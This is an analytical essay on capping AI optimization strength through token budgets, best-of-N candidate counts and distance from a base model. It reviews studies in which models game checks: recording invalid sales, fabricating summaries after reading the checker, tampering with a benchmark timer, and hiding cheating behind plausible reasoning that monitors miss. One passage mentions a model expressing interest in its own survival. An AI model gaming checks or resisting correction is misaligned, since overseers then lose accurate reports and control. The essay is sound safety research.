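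The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the value of the others. Under real preferences, though, two futures for the grid that differ in a single log entry are about equally good. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues don't expect grouping to help much, because if similar outcomes are reachable in the same circumstances, a group is no easier to reach than one of its members.

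That seems too pessimistic for broad groups. Nobody can arrange for the grid's logs to contain one exact sequence of entries, but a capable agent could nearly always keep the power on with the safety thresholds unchanged. If such a group is reachable in almost every world, the bound in the example drops from 4 million bits to about 4. The theorem then gives little reason to think the goal is dangerous, though a low bound doesn't prove that it's safe.

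The agent in the theorem also ignores the fact that the world already suits people to some extent, which is why doing nothing works fairly well. An agent that took this into account would be cautious about plans that lead to very unfamiliar situations. In the model, however, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world, and the agent then maximizes it without considering that it might be wrong.

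### The right amount of pressure

The paper's "Goldilocks" theorem is the part that supports a cap. It uses a number λ for optimization pressure. The agent chooses among policies at random, with the probabilities P that maximize

λ · (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀)

where P₀ spreads the probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. At λ = 0 the agent behaves as if it had no information, and as λ grows the proxy counts for more. The solution is the exponential weighting that Cross and colleagues use, with λ in place of k and the proxy reward as the target.

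Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better result than V₀, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a convenient proxy, a faint copy of the true reward plus independent noise, and shows that true value rises as λ starts to increase from zero. This shows only that a little optimization pressure is better than none. Showing that it is also better than full optimization requires the first theorem, which states that a perfect optimizer falls below the safety threshold when the proxy carries too little information.

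So the right λ exists under these conditions, but the proof doesn't show how to find it. The timer example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose P₀ is the base model's mix of patches and the timer scores are 0, 1 and 2. A real speed-up is worth 1 to people, and a patch that changes nothing is worth 0. The table gives the average true value of a patch for three possible levels of harm from tampering.

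| λ | Share of patches that tamper | Tampering costs 1 | Tampering costs 10 | Tampering costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.40 | 0.11 | −2.80 |
| 3 | 12.3% | 0.48 | −0.62 | −11.65 |
| 5 | 58.5% | −0.19 | −5.46 | −58.16 |

If tampering does 1 unit of damage, the best of these settings is λ = 3, which produces nearly the same mix of patches as the stronger model. If it does 10 units, the best is λ = 1. Above about 47 units, any pressure makes the outcome worse. These results are consistent with the theorem, because the noise in its convenient proxy is unrelated to true value, whereas the timer gives its top score to the worst patch. Choosing λ here requires knowing how often the base model tampers and how much damage that does, and anyone who knew that much about the exploit could probably fix the timer instead.

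### Fixing the goal instead

A cap would be unnecessary if the proxy were accurate enough for every plan the agent could choose. If its error never exceeds ε, the plan with the best proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the truly best plan, because the proxy can overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. This limit holds however hard the agent optimizes. But developers usually can measure the error only on tested examples, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a small error there doesn't guarantee a small error everywhere, since optimization may lead to plans that nobody tested.

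A more realistic hope is to keep correcting the goal. Marklund and colleagues, whose results cover only goals that stay fixed, recommend studying this. An agent could ask people when it's unsure, or learn from their reactions. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if their formula's coefficients stayed constant, training a new reward model at each of k stages would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k over the same total distance d. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeated updates reduced overoptimization, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimization always remained.

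Agents can also adapt to the corrections. When Beigi and colleagues closed some of the loopholes in their tests, the models exploited the remaining ones. Rewarding the models for real success stopped most of the cheating, but it quickly resumed when the flawed reward returned. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent organizing items into a hierarchy raised its score by making ever smaller groups, until many contained a single item. The developers restricted the number of levels and added another metric. In 15 runs, the agent never met all three of their criteria for a usable result at once, which suggests that the criteria conflicted.

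Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can usually patch a failure once it is known, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They also leave open whether their results apply to today's agents, which developers typically train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning. Such an agent may not be maximizing any fixed goal, and some of its failures may be incoherent mistakes unrelated to pursuing a goal too hard.

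Corrections also have to come before the harm occurs. The grid operator may not discover the loosened thresholds until the blackout, and a cap on optimization strength is meant for flaws that are found too late to correct.

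## Do reasoning tokens show how hard an agent is optimizing?

Reasoning tokens are the easiest of the six candidates to count, and developers already have several controls that make a model write more or fewer of them. If longer reasoning meant stronger optimization, developers could use these controls to set a safety cap.

### How token budgets work

The simplest control is a hard limit on output tokens. Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* says each request can set a maximum that covers the reasoning and the visible reply together. But an agent makes a new request at every step of its loop, and the limit applies to each request separately. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, an agent that takes 50 steps can still write 500,000. OpenAI offers the same kind of limit and recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when developers first try a model.

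A cut-off can also apply to the reasoning alone. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes how this works in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The software prompts the model to finish reasoning near a chosen limit. If the model hasn't finished by then, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model answers with whatever it has worked out so far. Software can also force a model to continue. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced a model's end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait", so the model kept reasoning and sometimes corrected itself.

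Anthropic's *Effort* describes an effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a lower setting, the model still reasons about hard problems, but less. It also makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one call, so the setting changes how the agent acts as well as how much it writes. For GPT-5.6, the level is only an upper limit, according to the testing software documentation from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, so the model may write no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt even at high effort. OpenAI also has a separate "pro" mode that does more work at the same effort level.

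Developers have to train a model to respond to these levels, and Raschka describes two ways to do it. They can show the model example answers that contain the right amount of reasoning for each level, or they can use reinforcement learning and charge the model for every token. He thinks that Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, probably learned from a reward something like this:

reward = task score − λ(e) × number of tokens

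Here e is the effort level, a number between 0 and 1, and λ(e) is the penalty per token, which is higher at low effort. DeepSeek trained V4's most intensive mode in a similar way, using a smaller length penalty and allowing longer outputs.

As with OpenAI's models, the levels vary from one Claude model to the next. The same level produces a different amount of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, whereas earlier Opus models defaulted to high. Developers can't avoid this by requesting a specific number of reasoning tokens, because newer Claude models reject such requests, according to Amazon Web Services' guide *Adaptive thinking*.

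Anthropic also offers a budget for the whole loop, as a test feature on some models. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of an agent with 100,000 tokens to check a code repository for security problems. In the first step the agent writes 5,000 tokens. In the second it reads 2,800 tokens of tool results and writes 4,000, and in the third it reads 1,200 and writes 6,000. This uses 19,000 tokens and leaves 81,000. The model sees a running countdown and paces its work, but it may go over the budget to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt.

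| Control | Tokens it covers | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output tokens | Reasoning and visible output in one request | Writing stops at the limit |
| Nemotron's reasoning budget | Reasoning in one response | Software ends the reasoning, then the model answers |
| Effort setting | Everything the model writes, including tool calls | No guaranteed number |
| Task budget | Everything the model writes, plus tool results, across the loop | The model can exceed it |

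### What the count leaves out

Even an exact token count measures only the text a model writes. A model does a lot of computation to produce each token, and that computation can include part of the solution, so the model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning about it. Larger models generally do more computation per token, so two models with equal token counts may have done different amounts of work. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) also points out that some experimental models reason in internal numerical states instead of words. Counting their written reasoning would miss most of what they do.

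The count also leaves out computation done by tools, such as a script that tests thousands of patches. In Anthropic's example, 4,000 of the 19,000 tokens are tool results, but the length of a result doesn't depend on how much computation the tool used.

The visible text is a poor guide to how much a model reasoned. Anthropic's interface may show only a summary of the reasoning or omit it, but Anthropic charges for all of it. In one example, a response of 348 tokens contains 312 reasoning tokens. Outside developers who stream a response get the reasoning token count only when the response is complete, so they can add up the reasoning after each step of the agent's loop but can't track it within a step.

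Reasoning can also carry over between turns, as it does by default in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. An agent could write a detailed plan in its first turn and follow it for twenty more with hardly any new reasoning. Its reasoning-token count would then be lowest while it carries out the plan, which is when it can do damage.

### Does more reasoning lead to more exploits?

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested this directly in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, using eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something the user wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent needs another $45,000 to meet its quarterly quota, but the only valid sale in its emails is worth about $30,000. It can reach the quota only by recording invalid sales, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In another, the model has to summarize three articles, but one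 of the files is empty, and the checking program accepts any text of 200 to 500 characters. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary. Two programming settings include an incorrect test, so a program can pass every test only by satisfying the incorrect one.

Six models attempted the tasks at low and high reasoning effort. The Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens, and the others used their developers' own low and high effort levels. Averaged over the eight settings, all six models exploited the tasks more often at high effort. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which it exploited the task less often at high effort. In the sales task, for example, the Claude models exploited the task less often at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more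 often.

The two Claude models each had their highest exploit rate, or tied for it, with reasoning switched off. Their exploit rates fell with a little reasoning and rose again with a lot.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had suggested that extra reasoning could reduce habitual exploits, by giving the model a chance to notice the problem and do something else, but could also increase exploits that take planning, by giving the model a chance to find them. The mixed results suggest that both happen, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

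Training had a much clearer effect than effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms, so the model with the largest increase exploited the tasks 2.7 times as often. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, perhaps because these models were trained largely on programming problems.

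However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning tokens. Reinforcement learning also rewards particular ways of getting a high score and makes models more competent. In the summarizing task, some of the models without the training had trouble getting far enough to cheat. The smallest increase, 32%, was between two OLMo models that both wrote out their reasoning, which suggests that the training did more than make models reason at length. A cap on reasoning tokens would make a trained model write less, but it wouldn't undo what the model had learned about getting a high score.

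The settings also don't include long programming jobs or long computer-use sessions, so we can infer little from the results about agents that run for hours on budgets of millions of tokens.

### When cheating takes less reasoning

A token cap works best when exploits need more reasoning than honest solutions, but exploits can also need less. Wang and colleagues used this to build TRACE, a detector that analyses a piece of reasoning in four steps.

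1. Cut the reasoning off at several points along its length.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately, several times if the answers vary.
3. Calculate the average proxy score at each point.
4. Plot the scores against the fraction of the reasoning used, and find the area under the curve.

Suppose two models each write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and get full marks. One solves the problem and can give the correct answer only after 900 tokens. The other has found a loophole and can give an acceptable answer after 100. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 at those points, the area under the curve of score against the fraction of reasoning completed is 0.1 for the first model and 0.9 for the second, although both wrote the same number of tokens.

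Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming problems and trained small models until they exploited them. In one version of the mathematics problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. To find out which answers relied on this ID, the researchers replaced it with a wrong number and checked whether the model failed. In another version, the checking program accepted any negative number. The models worked through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result.

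As a model learned to use the disguised answer, its TRACE score rose sharply. The length of its reasoning changed in much the same way as in a model trained without the loophole, so the number of tokens did not reveal the cheating. TRACE also outperformed a monitor, a second language model that checks the reasoning for signs of cheating. A detector's F1 score combines the share of cheating answers it catches with the share of flagged answers that really involve cheating. In a test with the disguised answer, TRACE had an F1 score of nearly 1, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In a similar programming test, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

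These results come from loopholes that the researchers made easy to use. The method would be less useful for an exploit that took a long time to work out. It also requires access to the full reasoning, which OpenAI's customers don't have, and it can't be used on a model that writes no reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smallest models, learned to skip its reasoning entirely in one of the programming settings.

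A loophole that takes little reasoning is a serious problem for a token cap. If an honest solution needs H tokens and an exploit needs E, a cap of C tokens works as intended when H ≤ C < E, because the agent has room for the honest solution but not for the exploit. When E ≤ C < H, the agent has room only for the exploit.

In the timer example, suppose a real speed-up takes 5,000 tokens to work out and tampering takes 500. A cap of 2,000 tokens then leaves tampering as the only way to improve the score. If the flaw in the timer instead took 20,000 tokens to find, a cap of 10,000 would allow the speed-up and prevent tampering. Someone who doesn't know about the flaw can't tell which case applies.

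Penalizing tokens during training could cause the same trouble. Suppose success earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. An honest speed-up that takes 5,000 tokens then scores 0.5, while tampering that takes 500 scores 0.95. Without the penalty, both would score 1. These numbers are invented, and neither Thinking Machines Lab nor DeepSeek has published its own. But whenever a training task has a quick loophole, a length penalty increases the incentive to use it.

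### Signs of hacking inside the model

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it produces each token. They trained several versions of each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, varying the share of reward-hacking examples in the training data from 0% to 100%. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of the 0% version from those of the 100% version. The classifier gives a probability of hacking at each token of a new response, and the average of these probabilities is the hacking signal.

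In the versions trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples, step-by-step reasoning raised the signal in Llama and Falcon compared with answering directly. In Qwen, reasoning raised the signal less or lowered it. Versions trained on 50% or 90% hacking examples already had a high signal, and reasoning made less difference. In the versions trained on no hacking examples, the signal stayed low at every reasoning length tested, from 64 to 512 tokens. This suggests that reasoning can strengthen a tendency to hack that training has already produced, but doesn't create one.

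The signal was high early in Llama's reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen's it rose towards the end. These patterns were similar at all four lengths, so an overseer couldn't simply cut off a dangerous final stretch.

Some of the difference could come from comparing two kinds of text, though. The researchers averaged the signal over the reasoning when a model reasoned first, and over the answer when it answered directly. And because the signal measures the model's internal state, a higher average doesn't necessarily mean more exploits.

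### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Longer reasoning may also go with a different kind of failure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that repeats across attempts, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, while variance is error that changes between attempts. The researchers call the ratio of variance to total error "error-incoherence". If total error is 0.20 and variance accounts for 0.15 of it, error-incoherence is 75%. It would be low for an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal and high for one that makes random mistakes.

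They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The half with longer reasoning was about as accurate as the half with shorter reasoning, but its errors were less consistent.

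Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved their performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget lets a model backtrack and correct itself. So an unusually long stretch of reasoning may be a sign that the model is struggling, while a larger budget gives it a better chance to recover. An overseer who cuts the budget in response to erratic behaviour in long runs could make that behaviour worse.

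How reasoning gets longer also seems to matter. Hägele and colleagues cite a finding by Ghosal and colleagues that artificially inserting extra reasoning tokens made a model's outputs more varied. Forcing a model to keep reasoning and giving it a larger budget may both produce more tokens, but they don't necessarily have the same effect.

Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* have offered another explanation for why longer attempts at the same question gave more varied answers. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make many of them look plausible. The variation would then come from the questions themselves, whichever model was answering. The objection is reasonable, because dividing the attempts by length doesn't show why some were long.

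Critics also object to the word "incoherence", because a ratio doesn't measure how large the errors are. If bias² is 0.000001 and variance is 0.001, error-incoherence is 99.9%, even though the model makes very few mistakes. Such a model could be excellent at carrying out long plans, including harmful ones. Critics also doubt that errors on test questions can show whether a far more capable AI would pursue a bad goal consistently.

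Hägele and colleagues mention a limitation that matters more for a cap: they believe the goals in their tasks had no meaningful flaws. When a goal is badly specified, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable. Their results therefore don't suggest that long reasoning protects against reward hacking by making an agent too erratic to do it.

Longer reasoning can also make performance worse. In 2025, Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned longer. For example, irrelevant details in a simple counting question distracted Claude models more as their reasoning grew longer. On some questions about AI risk, Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in its own survival after longer reasoning. A cap on reasoning tokens would help in such cases, even though the extra tokens brought the model no closer to its goal.

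### When longer reasoning makes a model safer

In other tests, longer reasoning has made models safer. In 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave the company's o1 models more time to reason while attackers tried to trick them into breaking their instructions. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and some almost stopped working, although there were important exceptions. Wu and colleagues later found that the benefit could reverse when attackers could see the reasoning, because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something harmful.

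Long reasoning also gives a monitor more to read. Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that monitors generally detected misbehaviour more easily when models reasoned for longer. This could be a reason to use a smaller model at high effort instead of an equally capable larger model at low effort. The smaller model would write more tokens, so a cap on reasoning would push developers towards the larger model, which would be harder to monitor.

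Extra text helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In the programming experiment by Wang and colleagues, the prompt contained a solution, and the models wrote plausible explanations for answers they had taken from it, so the monitor missed nearly all of the cheating. TRACE caught more by testing what the model could answer at each point in its reasoning. But it also needs some reasoning to work on, so a tighter cap on reasoning leaves both methods with less evidence.

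### Setting a token cap

A token cap limits the size of a job by restricting how much an agent can plan in words and how many approaches it can write out and compare. It also stops a confused agent from carrying on indefinitely. It can take effect before the agent's next action, which a limit based on results often can't. To cap a whole job, developers can add up the tokens from every request and stop sending new requests once the total reaches the cap.

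It is less clear how much this improves safety. The Claude results suggest that the best limit is between no reasoning and a large budget, but developers would have to find it separately for each model and type of task.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried changing the instructions. Telling models not to record invalid sales brought exploits close to zero in the sales task. In the summarizing task, telling them to skip anything they couldn't do reduced made-up summaries to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. These instructions don't limit how much the model reasons, but they were less effective in the programming tasks. Those that forbid a particular exploit also work only if somebody already knows about it.

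A tight cap can also do harm by interrupting an agent partway through a change, for example when it has edited only half of the files that need to change together. A countdown reduces this risk because the agent can prepare to stop. However, Anthropic warns that if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, the model may refuse the task, do only a small part of it or stop early. For a safety cap, stopping early may be acceptable if the agent reports what it has left undone.

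Anthropic recommends choosing a task budget by running ordinary jobs without one and starting from the 99th percentile of their token use. An overseer could use the same number as an alarm threshold. About one ordinary job in a hundred would set off the alarm, and a person could then look at what the agent was doing. This might catch an agent that was stuck or spending a long time looking for a way around the rules, but it wouldn't catch one that tampered with the timer after 500 tokens.

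## What does the number of candidates searched tell us?

The number of candidates lets us distinguish one long attempt at a task from twenty short ones, which a token count can't do. In best-of-N, the simplest kind of search, the model answers the same request N times without seeing its other answers, and the software keeps only the one that scores highest. The number of candidates is then also closely tied to how selective the software is.

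When a scorer picks the best of N answers sampled from a model, the chosen answer's score is, on average, in the top 1/(N+1) of scores for the answers the model would ordinarily give. Doubling N roughly halves that fraction, so each doubling adds about one bit on Yudkowsky's measure. This holds for any model and any task as long as ties are rare, so N is the clearest measure of how much search was done.

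### How far selection moves a model

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved two limits on what best-of-N can do. The first concerns KL divergence from the base model:

KL divergence ≤ ln N − (N−1)/N nats

Selection can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was before, so the divergence can't exceed ln N. Most answers gain less than that, so the divergence is lower than ln N. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model can give only two answers, which are equally likely, and one is better. As N grows, the better answer becomes almost certain and the formula's value grows without limit, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when the model seldom gives the same answer twice.

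The second limit is on the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a single fresh answer from the same model. The win rate is at most N/(N+1), because the fresh answer has a 1/(N+1) chance of being the best of all N+1 answers.

In the timer example, tampering gets the highest score, so the software submits a patch that tampers with the timer whenever the N patches include one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999^N. The software submits a useless patch only if all N patches do nothing, which has probability 0.9^N. Otherwise it submits an honest speed-up.

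| N | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Limit on win rate | Honest speed-up wins | Tampering wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Honest speed-ups are most likely to win at N = 45, where they win 94.7% of the time and tampering wins 4.4%. If tampering does as much harm as a speed-up does good, the best N is 38. If it does ten times as much harm, the best N is 22. If it does a hundred times as much, even one patch does slightly more harm than good.

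A cap on N also limits how much selection can increase harmful behaviour. If the base model does something harmful in a fraction ε of its answers, best-of-N does it in at most a fraction Nε, however highly the scorer rates the harmful answers. Choosing among ten patches from the base model therefore can't raise tampering above 1%. An overseer unaware of the timer's flaw doesn't know ε, but still knows that selection can multiply it by at most ten. This limit is weak when the model's starting rate is high. With the stronger model, ten patches would include tampering 65% of the time.

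### Choosing N from a sample

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality rises and then falls as N grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) later attributed the fall to the winner's curse, in which the highest score is often an overestimate, like the winning bid in an auction with many bidders.

They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as N increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold.

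Their method for finding it, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both the proxy score and a trusted score, perhaps from a judge too expensive to use every time. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile under best-of-N has the density N·u^(N−1), so if r(u) is the true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected quality is

∫ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

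HedgeTune finds the number of candidates, N, at which the expected true quality of the selected answer stops rising. Suppose, for example, that an answer's true quality equals its score percentile, except that the highest-scoring answers are worthless. The best N is 4 if the top 5% are worthless and 31 if only the top 0.1% are.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune with small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune found a good stopping point where true quality peaked and then fell. If the proxy disagreed with true quality from the start, the best choice was not to select at all. They also tried a softer rule that picks randomly among the N answers, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance. In a test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned version of this rule gave about 10% higher true quality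 than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 candidates.

But this works only if the sample contains the exploit. A sample of 1,000 patches from the base model has a 37% chance of including no tampering, and HedgeTune's result would then give no reason to limit N.

### The scorer sets the safe number

Searching more candidates is safer when the scorer is more accurate. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, using a simulated robot arm that had to move objects without breaking safety rules. At each decision, a model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulation predicted their results and scored them. With one candidate, the robot broke a rule in 10.3% of episodes. With 75 candidates, the rate fell to 4.5% under an accurate simulation but only to 9.1% under deliberately flawed ones. In one group of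 tasks that involved avoiding people, going from 30 to 75 candidates under a flawed simulation raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers selected that group because it showed the effect strongly, so it isn't typical.

Searching more candidates can lead to more unsafe choices even when the software filters out those that look unsafe. When the software chose only among movements that a flawed simulation predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Larger pools contained more unsafe movements that the simulation failed to detect.

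Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the trouble starts for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions. Right answers have the higher average, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the wider spread, σ_w against σ_c. With a few candidates the averages decide the winner, and with many the extremes do. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

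N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

N* is very sensitive to the scorer. If right answers average 1 point higher than wrong ones, N* is about 260 when the wrong answers' spread is larger by 0.3, but only 23 when it is larger by 0.4. In the real reward models that Yano and colleagues examined, right answers averaged higher scores and wrong answers often varied more, so this dangerous pattern seems common.

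They also built a stopping rule that needs no trusted scores. It splits the scores seen so far into two groups, estimates N*, and stops the search once the number of candidates exceeds N*, but never before 32 candidates. With a scorer that was especially prone to reward hacking, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation. But it assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one, which is false in the timer example because the highest-scoring patches are the ones that tamper.

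Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) compared two reward models in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, using the same candidate answers and safety filter for both. They collected 256 answers to each of about 900 prompts designed to elicit harmful content, removed those that the filter rejected, and had each reward model choose among the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen answer was harmful. As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of harmful choices rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model. With the other, it fell to 6.8%, so a cap on N that suited the first model would have made the second less safe.

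Wachi and colleagues also show that a scorer can be very accurate on average and still fail. In their example, each candidate has probability ε of being harmful, and a harmful candidate is always chosen if one appears. The probability of a harmful choice from N candidates is therefore given by the timer formula, 1 − (1−ε)^N. As ε shrinks, the average errors of the filter and the reward model shrink too, but about 3/ε candidates are always enough to make a harmful choice 95% likely.

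The best number of candidates to search also depends on the penalty for a mistake. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then checked that program with more thorough tests. A correct program earned a point, and a faulty one that had passed the first tests lost points. Even with free computation, the limit that gave the highest score was often fewer than 10 attempts, because the problems that took many attempts were harder and more of their passing programs were faulty.

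### The same N under different rules

N doesn't describe how the software picks the winner. Suppose it has 100 patches from the base model and uses one of four rules.

| Rule | Honest speed-up | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Most common kind of patch | Almost never | Almost never |
| Any patch at random | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Random patch among those with a better timer score than the original program | 99% | 1% |
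| Highest timer score | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The majority vote nearly always chooses a patch that changes nothing. The third rule is the best of the four, and its tampering rate stays at 1% with more candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general formula. If a candidate passes the check with probability s, and is both correct and passes with probability a, then a random choice among the passing candidates is correct with probability (a/s)(1 − (1−s)^N). As N grows, this probability rises towards a/s and never falls. So on a given task, the rise and fall under best-of-N depends on always taking the top score.

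The rules also give different results on real tasks. Iyengar reports that on one set of mathematics problems, at least one of a small model's many answers was correct 98% of the time, but a majority vote was correct only about 43% of the time. On another set, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several checkers gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that AI judges accepted. On difficult science questions, the combined score did worse than a single judge.

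### Candidates inside an agent's run

Most coding agents don't use best-of-N. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents, nine of which let the model direct the work. Six of those nine, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, make a single attempt and revise it after each test, so their outer N is 1 no matter how many versions they try.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) gave agents a task much like the timer example, making whole applications run faster. In 419 of 480 runs, the agent measured the program's performance along the way. In 31 traced runs that each produced at least two correct versions, there were 70 changes from one correct version to the next, of which 36 made the program faster and 26 set a new record for that run. An agent that keeps the fastest version is doing a kind of best-of-N inside one run. The number of edits is only a rough guide to the number of versions.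 In *TensorBench* (2026), another coding benchmark, Codex 5.3 made a median of 13 edits in failed runs and 5 in successful ones, so a high edit count can reflect difficulty more than effective search.

Feedback can also help a search solve more problems with fewer candidates. The search method in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) runs a test with and without each patch. If the test passes both times, it never triggered the bug, so the method rejects the patch and stops searching that part of the code. It solved 264 of 500 problems with an average of 3.12 attempts each, while a standard method with eight samples solved 234.

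Other candidates appear only in the model's reasoning. A model may consider five ways to speed up a program and write only one patch. *First Try Matters* (2025) recovers such candidates by having a second model read the reasoning line by line and record every candidate answer it finds. This method requires written reasoning, but some models reason in internal numerical states instead. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied one whose design lets researchers decode the answer it would give at each step. In 32% of cases, the model leaned towards one answer and then dropped it, without writing anything down.

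In tree search and evolutionary search, the software does keep a list of candidates, but they are not independent. The software picks promising programs and asks the model to improve them, so an exploit can spread from one candidate to the next. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a scheduling program that scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all used this exploit, and so did over a third of all candidates. The formula 1 − (1−ε)^N doesn't apply, because finding the exploit once makes it far more likely to appear again.

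Candidates also differ in how many tokens they take. In the same experiments, an evolved candidate took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the method and task, while an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. When Oved and colleagues gave both approaches the same number of tokens and removed the exploits, evolution's advantage shrank to 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

More search doesn't reliably repair a bad solution. Zhao and colleagues ran coding agents with tree search and with two forms of step-by-step refinement. The gap between visible and hidden test results never closed as the search went on, and the worst cases often got worse. The strategy that produced the largest gap varied by agent.

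Even a fixed N can understate the search when an agent chooses among N candidates repeatedly. The robot chose among up to 75 candidates at each decision and could make 40 decisions in an episode, for a total of up to 3,000 candidates.

For agents, it may be more useful to count how often they use the scorer. In the timer example, the overseer would log every run of the timer, including runs on patches that the agent tested and discarded and on patches that a script generated. The count would still leave out ideas that the agent rejected in its reasoning. An agent that found the flaw by reading the timer's code could also tamper with the timer on the first run, when the count would be only one.

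## What does distance from a base model tell us?

If a base model almost never does anything harmful, a second model that behaves in nearly the same way should be nearly as safe, however it was trained and however long it reasons. KL divergence from the base model measures how much the second model's behavior differs. Unlike the number of candidates, it also reflects changes that come from training.

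Developers usually compute the divergence by averaging over what the new model does, so it is large when the new model often does things that the base model rarely does. If the new model ever does something that the base model never does, the divergence is infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability. On that measure, moving 5% of the probability to tampering adds about the same distance whether the base model tampers once in a thousand runs or never.

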